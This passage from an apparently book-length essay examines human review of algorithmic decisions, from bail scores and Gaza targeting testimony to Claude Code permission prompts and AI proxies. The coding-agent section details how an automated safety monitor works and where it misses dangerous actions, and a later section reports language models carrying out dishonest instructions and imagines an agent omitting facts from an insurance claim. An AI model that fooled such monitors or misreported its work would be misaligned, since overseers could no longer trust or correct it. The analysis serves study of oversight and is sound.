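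The software recommended release for some defendants whose judges did not see the recommendation. Among these defendants, 14 per cent of those who had to post bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8 per cent of those released without bail. The judges may have spotted a danger that the software missed, or the bail order may have made rearrest more likely, for example if someone who could not pay lost their job while in jail. The raw figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

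Imai, Shin and colleagues argue that this uncertainty exposes a flaw in risk scores. A score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but to choose well, the judge also needs to know what the defendant would do if bail were required. Some people would offend either way, and some would not offend either way. Others would offend only if released without bail, and a few only if bail were required. If a man would be arrested again regardless, requiring bail does not prevent the crime, even though the prediction was correct. The researchers propose "triage scores" that count the results of both decisions. They do not build such a score for any court, but they show how to use the same idea to compare the decisions of judges alone, judges with software and software alone, provided that researchers can see everything the judge saw. In Utah they obtained the judges' files, including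 the police accounts, which makes that condition plausible.

The aid office can find out whether a family it refused lost its home, but not whether a family it paid would have managed without the money. Caseworkers can learn whether their overrides help only if the office follows up with the families it refuses, and few offices have a reason to do that unless someone requires it.

### What a recommendation does for the judge

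A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the recommendations changed decisions even when the software's predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, so information alone cannot explain the change.

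Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame. If someone they release commits a crime, they can point out that the official tool advised release. Some of the blame then shifts from the human to the machine, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a human operator is blamed for what a machine did. This may be welcome if fear of blame was leading judges to jail harmless people, but it would also protect a judge who followed a bad recommendation without reading the file.

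Judges do not use this cover equally for everyone. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined how Kentucky judges responded when the state introduced a default of release without cash bail for lower-risk defendants. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the Kentucky evidence, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew, and releases did not rise overall. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) also found little or no effect on the number of people jailed in Kentucky, where the median judge overruled the default of release about two-thirds of the time. Even when a score treats two people identically, judges' overrides can bring back a racial gap.

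A judge's reasons for following the software can also have little to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards they returned to their usual practice, and misconduct barely changed throughout. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the software more often, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. If caseworkers in an aid office start agreeing with the ranking after a critical newspaper story, the office should not assume that their decisions have improved.

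### A child-protection hotline with wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each call, software produces a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the long-term risk to the child, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the software's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as an accidental experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

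The researchers recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. They could then compare calls that displayed similar scores, some correct and some not, and check whether the workers treated them alike. This avoids the selective labels problem because the correct score is the benchmark, so nobody needs to know what later happened to the child.

The workers were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even when its recommendation was strong enough that rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. Like the caseworker who holds the mother's dismissal letter, they had information besides the score, since they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family in the county's records. A worker who had already read a file full of earlier reports as part of the job would find a very low score implausible.

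This is the most encouraging field evidence that people notice a machine's factual errors. But a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software would have produced if it had worked properly. A worker who moved towards the corrected score moved towards a better prediction, though that score could still be mistaken about the child. The fault also could not show whether workers would object to a score that was calculated as designed but used a standard they rejected.

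Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) came closer to that question in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysing four years of the hotline's decisions and interviewing the workers. If the county had followed the software alone, the gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated would have been 20 per cent. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. The workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the software's limitations.

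The overrides therefore narrowed a racial gap in Pennsylvania and widened one in Kentucky. One possible reason is that the hotline workers thought the software might be unfair and corrected for it, while the Kentucky judges were deciding whom to trust with the leniency the state had asked for. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better. Investigations can protect children, but they can also frighten families or break them up. The county therefore cannot say whether the workers improved on the software until it decides whether it would rather investigate a family needlessly or miss a child in danger.

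### Testimony about targeting in Gaza

The shortest recorded reviews come from war, and the evidence for them is testimony. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The Guardian published accounts from the same sources. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, described a system called Lavender that marked Palestinian men in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. They said it listed as many as 37,000 people at one point.

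One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. They also said the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. Neither side has released records that would let outsiders count or time the reviews, so the 20-second figure remains a claim by people who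 say they did the work.

If the officers' account is accurate, reviewers had formal power over each strike but almost no knowledge to base a decision on, and their check could catch hardly any of the mistakes that mattered. Confirming that a target was male would expose a woman whom the system had marked in error, but it would not catch a police officer or aid worker whose phone records resembled a fighter's. To catch that mistake, a reviewer would need independent evidence of the person's role, which could not be found in 20 seconds.

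The sources also said that commanders had set in advance how many civilian deaths they would accept in an attack on a low-ranking suspect. The military replied that it assesses proportionality for each strike individually. If the sources are right, commanders had made the most serious value judgement before the reviewer saw the suspect's name. Santoro's argument that people should settle such thresholds beforehand doesn't by itself defend this, because it depends on somebody answering publicly for the threshold and monitoring how the system performs under it. Whether the law requires more than a brief check is a question for the debate on weapons policy.

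### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer to approve each command before running it. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people responded to those prompts. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check that lets the agent work longer without interruption.

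According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent. But many users also avoided the prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules that let most or all commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

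When the agent instead presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and the developer knows better than anyone whether it matches what she wants. A command comes in the middle of something else, may take technical knowledge to interpret, and is nearly always harmless. Some rejected plans were probably sound ones that the user wanted to adjust, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users caught bad plans. It does show that the same people, using the same product, often push back when the decision concerns their own aims.

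Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

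The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. If the company had kept both safeguards, the catch rate would have risen from 89 to about 89.6 per cent. That gain would require a person to approve everything the check lets through, which would add a great many interruptions.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the problem of Bainbridge's operators, who could not keep watching a display on which little happened. But part of the drop may be because the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt were quicker and less careful from the start.

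The testers had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if it were deleted. A developer protecting her own company's database might look harder, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for real work. It may also be too high, because people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. In addition, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look like sensible problem-solving.

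Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which a person approved the commands, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The flagging system may also pick up different things in the two modes. All of these comparisons come from Anthropic or a vendor it paid, and outsiders lack the session data needed to repeat them.

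### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of an earlier version. Commands that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. For riskier ones, a separate AI model reads the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued, and decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to approve something, and found that the checker did worse on real cases when the explanations and the results of earlier commands were left in. GPT-4V's fluent reasons for a wrong skin diagnosis similarly misled laypeople.

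The engineers had to balance catching dangerous actions against wrongful overrides, as the aid office would. A fast first filter missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set from real sessions, but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second step, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both steps could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent. The choice between these settings depends on how much interruption people will accept to avoid a given harm, and the company made that choice for its users.

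In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had told the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In another example, an agent asked to "cancel my job" may be about to delete a colleague's job with a similar name. Technical knowledge can't settle whether the user meant that, so someone has to ask her. The system therefore returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and stops if nobody is there to ask.

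Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers wrote that the check is no substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure. That advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent unless reviewers see a few important changes and know they are important, which is a different task from answering sixty prompts in an afternoon.

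### Volume, time, feedback and authority

The four settings gave reviewers very different working conditions.

| Setting | Cases per reviewer | Time per case | What the reviewer learns afterwards | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | About 600 in three and a half years | Decision from a report, then a hearing of under five minutes | Misconduct by people they released, nothing about people they jailed | The whole decision |
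| Child-protection hotline | One call after another | Enough to question the caller and search the records | Later reports about the same family | Whether to investigate, with a supervisor's approval for some calls |
| Targeting in Gaza, by the officers' account | Dozens a day | About 20 seconds | Unknown | Approve or reject a name |
| Coding agent | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day | No published figure | Visible damage, if any | Approve or reject a command |

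The table can't isolate a cause because the settings differ in too many ways, including how researchers scored the reviewers. They compared judges with software at predicting misconduct, compared hotline workers' choices with a corrected score, and exposed testers to a planted danger. Some explanations still fit better than others.

Formal authority to override software explains little about how well people oversee it. Judges could reject a recommendation for any reason, but most of them did worse than the software when they overrode it. Developers could refuse any command but almost never did. Hotline workers had slightly less authority than judges or developers, since some of their overrides needed a supervisor's approval, yet they have the best record of noticing when the software was wrong.

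Time matters mainly because of what the reviewer can do with it. Twenty seconds is too short to gather evidence about anyone. Five minutes would be enough for a judge to ask a defendant whether he has a job and someone to stay with, but the judges in the mid-Atlantic city typically asked no questions. By talking with callers, the hotline workers got information that did not come from the software. In the aid office, a caseworker with ten minutes and a telephone could do more for the mother who lost her job than one with half an hour and only the system's screen.

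Judges get one-sided feedback, which may make them too quick to jail people. A judge hears when someone she released commits a violent crime, but never learns that someone she jailed would have turned up to court on time. This could explain why the weaker judges tend to jail low-risk people after somebody else's violent arrest. In the aid office the bias could run either way, depending on whether caseworkers hear more from auditors about grants they should have refused or from families about grants they should have paid. Telling caseworkers about both kinds of mistake, in proportion to how often each occurs, would require few resources.

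The number of cases per reviewer probably matters most for the coding agent, where a dangerous command is rare and looks like the fifty before it. The obvious remedy is to prompt users less often, and how they treat plans suggests which questions to keep. For the aid office, that would mean requiring fewer signatures on individual refusals and regularly asking the council, in plain language, about what the ranking favours, while the council can still say no.

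## Agents that decide for a person who cannot answer in time

An agent can consult its user only if she can answer in time. When a car is about to hit someone, there is too little time to ask. An unconscious patient cannot decide. A traveller on a long flight could decide, but nobody can reach her. In each case the decision has to come from somewhere else, such as a rule engineers wrote, instructions the person left, or somebody's guess about what she would want.

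### Seconds before a crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

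| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any hard braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
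| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They also meant it to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

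The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The crash shows that a human backup can help, but only if they are already watching, because this software alerted the operator too late for anyone to respond.

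Many studies have measured how long drivers take to respond to such a call. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take back control from a car that has been driving itself. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. In an analysis of 520 cases that it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. If Uber's alarm had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted the collision, the car would have hit Herzberg before a driver who needed 2.72 seconds could steer or brake.

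Drivers may also touch the brake before they understand what is happening on the road. Experiments commonly give seven seconds of warning, but some studies in the review found that drivers were still poorly aware of their surroundings after that time. Researchers have recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, and in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulated, the recommended warning exceeded the takeover time by six seconds on average. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

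These figures cover only the time needed to get a car under control. Weighing one person's safety against another's would take longer, and in an emergency there are rarely even ten seconds. Whoever writes the car's rules therefore makes that choice, sometimes without thinking of it as one. Uber's engineers had set the car to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether, not if it would just make the collision less severe. This rule and the pause avoided some unnecessary emergency stops but put anyone in the road at greater risk. By the definition used for the aid office, this was an ethical decision, and the operator had no part in it. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and switched the manufacturer's emergency braking back on.

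The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). She had plainly neglected her job, so she only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. But Uber had given her a kind of job that Bainbridge had said 35 years earlier even motivated people do badly, and the NTSB found that the company had done too little to address this problem.

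### The ethical knob

When nobody can make a choice in the last seconds before a crash, it has to be made beforehand. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) consider leaving that choice to the passenger. They imagine a self-driving car with a dial that has three settings for crashes in which someone is bound to die. On the altruistic setting, the car sacrifices its passenger to save other people. On the egoistic setting, it sacrifices other people to save its passenger. On the impartial setting, it gives every life equal weight and takes the course that kills the fewest people.

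Because real crashes involve probabilities, one proposal for self-driving cars includes a dial that the passenger can set anywhere between 0 and 1. The setting is the weight given to her own life, and other people's lives get the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose she sets her own weight at 0.6, leaving 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, whereas an impartial car, which weights both lives equally, would still swerve.

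The main argument for the dial is legal. Many legal systems excuse a driver who saves her own life at a stranger's expense, under the state of necessity defence. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, so the defence may not cover him. Contissa and colleagues think that programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger would be unjustifiable anywhere. The dial lets the person whose life is at risk make the choice, though she might still owe compensation to the victims, and an egoistic setting could raise her insurance premium. A practical argument is that if the law made impartial cars compulsory, some people might stay with more dangerous human-driven ones, because surveys suggest that people approve of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects them.

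Gogoll and Müller, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, argue instead that a compulsory setting serves everyone better. Suppose that a hundred times a year a car must either hit two pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. If every car is impartial, a hundred passengers die, and if every car is egoistic, two hundred pedestrians die. Someone who is a pedestrian as often as a passenger therefore runs twice the risk when all cars are egoistic. Yet whatever others choose, each person makes herself safer by setting her own car to egoistic.

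The argument assumes that people are pedestrians about as often as they are passengers. Someone who never rides in such a car would bear the risks of other people's settings and gain nothing, which weakens the case for a dial. A passenger who sets the dial at home also lacks the excuse of a driver in an emergency, who is in danger and has no time to think. Contissa and colleagues accept part of this point. They say that a person who chooses in advance can't rely on the difference between letting a car run on and steering it into someone, and they worry about extreme settings. If a passenger valued her life 99 times as highly as a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare her a 2 per cent risk of death. They leave it to lawmakers and courts to decide how much selfishness to allow, and would hold the manufacturer liable if the dial allowed an illegal setting.

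Someone also has to choose how the car adds up harms to several people before the dial's settings mean anything, and the passenger never sees this choice. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 per cent chance. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. A car that protects whoever is worst off swerves, because nobody then faces more than a 60 per cent chance. Contissa and colleagues find the second rule counterintuitive, and most people would probably agree.

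*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory ethics settings and concludes that cars should have none. Leaving them out does not entirely avoid the problem, since Uber's braking rule divided risk between people without anyone calling it an ethics setting. The Tempe crash also shows that such settings may matter little in practice, because weights for human lives have no effect if the software classifies the person ahead as a vehicle in the next lane. Better detection and earlier braking would have helped Herzberg, whatever setting the passenger had chosen.

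A person can reasonably leave instructions about risks to herself, but she has much less right to do so about risks to strangers. A legal limit on the settings she can choose, or a single public setting for everyone, therefore seems more defensible than a free choice.

### Patients who can no longer decide

End-of-life care seems a better fit for advance instructions, because the patient's own life is at stake. When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a relative or another proxy. Under the substituted judgement standard, the proxy should choose what the patient would have chosen, which may differ from what the proxy wants or thinks best. If nobody can tell what that would be, doctors and proxies fall back on the patient's best interests.

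Proxies often misjudge what a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and their proxies separately answered the same questions about imaginary treatment decisions. Proxies gave the patient's answer 68 per cent of the time, and did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would match half the time, so being close to the patient helps less than most families would expect.

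In advance care planning, a person discusses and records the treatment she would want if she became seriously ill. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that planning often turns into a single session of form-filling. Clinicians frequently can't find forms completed at another hospital, and many people don't know they can revise theirs. So a doctor may have a ten-year-old form that covers a different illness, or no form at all.

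In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor as a further source of evidence. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various conditions, and a program would use a patient's characteristics, such as age and sex, to estimate what she would want. If 80 per cent of people like her would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicts refusal is right 80 per cent of the time, more often than the average proxy. But it is always wrong about people whose values differ from those of their group.

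In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model on material such as a patient's own writing and past treatment decisions, so that its prediction would reflect her values and not only her group's. They argued that this is technically feasible and ethically desirable, but they did not test it on patients. Most people's emails contain very little about resuscitation, so a model could learn someone's turns of phrase from them and produce a convincing statement in her voice about a subject she never considered.

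Sim and colleagues asked 15 people in Singapore to build something similar for themselves by training an agent, based on the language model GPT-4o, to act as their proxy. All were aged 40 or over, and most had personal or family experience of serious illness. Six could not name a person they trusted as a proxy. The participants then considered five scenarios, each asking whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. The scenarios ranged from a treatable infection, through incurable cancer and costly dependence on a nursing home, to a patient with weeks to live and relatives who disagree. The participants and their agents agreed on 65 of the 75 decisions (86.7 per cent).

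The 86.7 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the human proxies' 68 per cent, because the two come from different people answering different questions, and no human proxies took part in the Singapore workshops. The participants' answers may also have been easy to predict. If most wanted resuscitation after an infection and refused it near death, an agent that gave everyone those answers would have scored well without learning any individual's preferences. A fair test would compare the trained agent's predictions with those fixed answers and with a relative's predictions for the same patients.

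The participants judged their agents within the same workshop, while they could all still speak for themselves. A proxy has to speak for someone months or years later, after an illness that may have changed her mind. Healthy people who find the thought of being bedbound unbearable can find life still worth living when it happens, and people who expected to cope can find that they don't. The most important test would be to train an agent now, ask the same people again in two years, and compare its old predictions with their new answers, especially among those who have fallen ill since. Until someone does this, high agreement on the day shows mainly that the agent understood what people had just told it.

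Even if an AI could accurately predict what a patient would choose, it would be unclear whether it should have the authority to decide. A prediction that a patient would refuse treatment is evidence about her wishes but not a refusal, just as a friend's confident guess about someone's vote is not a vote. Relatives are only predicting too, so there is a strong case for relying on the more accurate predictor if all that matters is substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. But some people name a husband or daughter because they want that person to decide, and would accept a wrong guess from someone who knows them and has to live with the result.

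Participants were divided about the agent's role. Some wanted it to help them think through their wishes or teach them about the decisions ahead. Others wanted it to defend their wishes in a dispute, or act as a proxy if a person signed off on its choices. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks up for them in conversations about care, and want clear rules on oversight and on when to switch it off.

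Human sign-off would be a weaker safeguard here than it sounds. ChatGPT's advice swayed people in the trolley experiments, and a daughter at a bedside, reading a fluent paragraph in her mother's style, is under more strain than they were. The agent could help her more by showing what her mother said, with dates, and pointing out what her mother never addressed. The agent may be most useful earlier, while the mother can still answer. If it predicts her answers and asks her about the ones it is unsure of, she can correct it and discuss the hard cases with her daughter, and the family will have less to guess later.

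When there is little evidence of what a patient would want, doctors have a reason to treat her while her family finds out more. They can stop a treatment if it turns out that she would not have wanted it, but they cannot start one after she has died. This does not justify overriding a clear refusal, because treating someone against her will is itself a serious wrong.

### A request that arrives during a flight

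An agent whose user is temporarily away has an advantage over a self-driving car or a medical proxy, because the user will return. For the next few hours, it may only need to avoid doing anything she can't correct.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), applies to this kind of agent. The researchers treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. They say an agent's freedom should depend on features of the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, how much sensitive information the task needs, and whether anyone can undo the action. They want stricter controls on irreversible acts, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

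They also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it refers to the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that today's AI systems comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. When agents pass tasks to other agents, a request that matches nobody's intentions can pass through many of them without anyone questioning it. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or ask a person to verify it. They offer a framework but no experiment. Asking a person also doesn't help when that person cannot answer in time.

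Suppose a woman boards a nine-hour flight without internet access. Her 78-year-old father has signed a form that lets her manage his health records, and she uses an AI agent to organize them and book his appointments. Two hours into the flight, a hospital asks the agent for his full medical record because he has broken his hip and needs an operation. The record includes his medicines, his allergies and notes from a period of depression thirty years ago that he has never mentioned to his children. In a case like this, the agent should check its authority, ask her, wait for an answer until a deadline, take the most reversible action it is permitted to take, record its reasons and offer a review afterwards.

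The agent should first confirm the request by contacting the hospital through a number it finds independently, because a fraudster could have sent the message. The records are about the father, and his daughter has only limited authority over them, so she can't give the agent more authority than she has. Being able to open the file doesn't mean the agent may send it. Suppose the daughter left a standing instruction: "If a hospital is treating Dad, give them his medicines and allergies. Ask me about anything else." The agent could then send the medicines and allergies, provided that the father's form allows her to share them.

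Next the agent asks what to do, and it can ask people other than the daughter. Her father may be awake, and it is his record. If he is too confused to decide, the agent could ask her brother, if she has named him as a backup. The agent should also ask the hospital what it needs and why. The hospital's software may request everything by default, and the anaesthetist may want only a list of medicines. The message to the daughter should say what the hospital wants, and what the agent will do, and when, if she does not reply. Users of coding agents approve nearly every prompt they see, so one clear question about what she wants is more useful than ten requests for permission.

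The deadline should depend on the harm that waiting would do. Delay was one of the costs in the rule for deciding which files to review, and here it can decide the matter. Let p be the chance that releasing some information is wrong, H the harm if it is, and D the harm from waiting until the daughter lands. Among the actions that the agent has permission to take, releasing now makes sense if

p × H < D

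With invented figures, the medicines list might have p at 1 per cent, H at 5 and D at 50, because the surgeon needs to know about blood thinners this afternoon. Here p × H is 0.05, far less than D, so the agent should send the list at once. For the notes on depression, p might be 20 per cent, H 50 and D 2. Here p × H is 10, which is more than D, so the notes should wait. Splitting the request gives each part its own deadline. The agent should also check any deadline that someone else sets, because a false emergency is a common way to hurry people into a mistake.

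If time runs out, the agent should take the most reversible action available. A disclosure can't be undone once a doctor has read it, so the agent should disclose only as much as the doctor needs. It could send the list alone, or open the relevant page for an hour instead of sending a copy. It could tell the hospital which family doctor holds the full record and has the authority to discuss it, and prepare the rest of the release for the daughter to approve when she lands. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, because the father may bleed to death if the surgeon operates without knowing about a blood thinner.

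The case is harder when the agent has no standing instruction. The father is unconscious, the brother does not answer, and the agent can see the blood thinner on the screen. Under a strict rule, the agent has no permission to tell the hospital and must refer it to someone who does. Most people would think badly of a neighbour who held the pill bottle and followed that rule. Agents could have a narrow emergency exception that lets them tell a verified clinician the minimum needed to prevent serious and immediate harm. But the company that provides the agent should write the exception in advance, publish it, and let users switch it off. An agent that invented its own exceptions would be easy to deceive, and users could not predict what it would do with their secrets.

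Then, before the outcome is known, the agent records what it did. The record should include the request, the number it called, the people it tried to reach and when, and the information it sent or withheld. A written justification is useful too, but language models' explanations don't always reflect what drove their choices, so the daughter also needs the original messages and their times.

When she lands, the agent shows her the decision before any ordinary notifications and tells her what she can still change. She can approve the rest of the release, refuse it, or close the hospital's access. She can also revise the instruction, perhaps by adding her father's heart scans to the list or, if she learns he would prefer it, by having the agent ask his sister instead. Her father should see the record too, once he is well enough, because she was deciding about his life.

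Standing instructions, like care plans, go out of date. An instruction to share her father's medicine list can be harmful if the list is two years old, so the instruction should have a renewal date, and the agent should ask again after a long gap or in an unfamiliar situation. If she doesn't answer, the agent should not take her silence as consent, and may do only what she, or someone else with authority, had already allowed.

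### Vague goals and shifted blame

The daughter wants her agent to behave well, but a user can also find it convenient not to know exactly what her agent does while she is away. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a task in which people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting, about three-quarters were honest. When they only set the machine a goal, choosing a point between accuracy and profit, more than 80 per cent cheated to some degree.

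This is probably because setting a goal lets someone profit from a lie without telling anyone to lie. The researchers also found that language models were more willing than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. Prohibitions reduced this, and worked best when they named the specific kind of cheating. The sums were small and came from research budgets, so people may be more careful when the money belongs to an insurer or a hospital, and less careful when the sums are large.

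The daughter might tell her agent to get the insurer to pay for her father's operation. The agent could then leave an earlier injury off the claim form without her ever asking it to. Telling it to "submit the claim with the hospital's report attached, and don't leave out earlier injuries" would make such an omission less likely and harder for her to ignore. Uber's test car raised a similar problem, because a target of few false alarms didn't specify who would bear the extra risk.

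People may also find it easier to escape blame by delegating to machines. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For about half, the agent was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had matched to the participants' accuracy. The people affected could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 4 euros, depending on whether the decider had delegated and whether the result was good.

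When the outcome was bad, deciders who had relied on their own work received 0.85 euros on average, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 1.30 euros, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to another person brought no such advantage. Deciders received an average of 0.83 euros when the other person failed and 0.73 euros when they failed themselves. When the outcome was good, delegating to the algorithm or to a person made no significant difference.

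Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines, but their evidence is weak. They measured how other people rewarded the deciders, and did not ask how guilty the deciders felt. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so it could be chance. The gap in rewards was significant for machines and not for people, but this does not establish that the two gaps differ. If delegating to machines does have an advantage, the deciders did not exploit it. They delegated to the algorithm 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who expected to have made more mistakes delegated more often.

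Still, the finding agrees with Albright's suggestion that a software recommendation protects judges from blame. In Tempe, however, the blame fell on the operator, who had not chosen the software or its braking rule. Blame may depend on whether the public sees the person as having delegated the task or as responsible for watching the software. A company that delegates to software and hires someone to watch it could then escape some blame for both reasons.

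The record the agent keeps for the daughter could make this harder if it stores her exact instructions beside each action and notes which rules came from the provider. If the agent left an injury off the claim, the insurer could then see whether she had asked for that or set a goal that encouraged it, or whether the agent had ignored her.

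## What laws and courts require of human review

When an organisation blames its software, or the employee who approved the software's choice, a court may have to decide whether a person really took part in the decision. This matters under two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties for the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet.

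### Decisions that software makes alone

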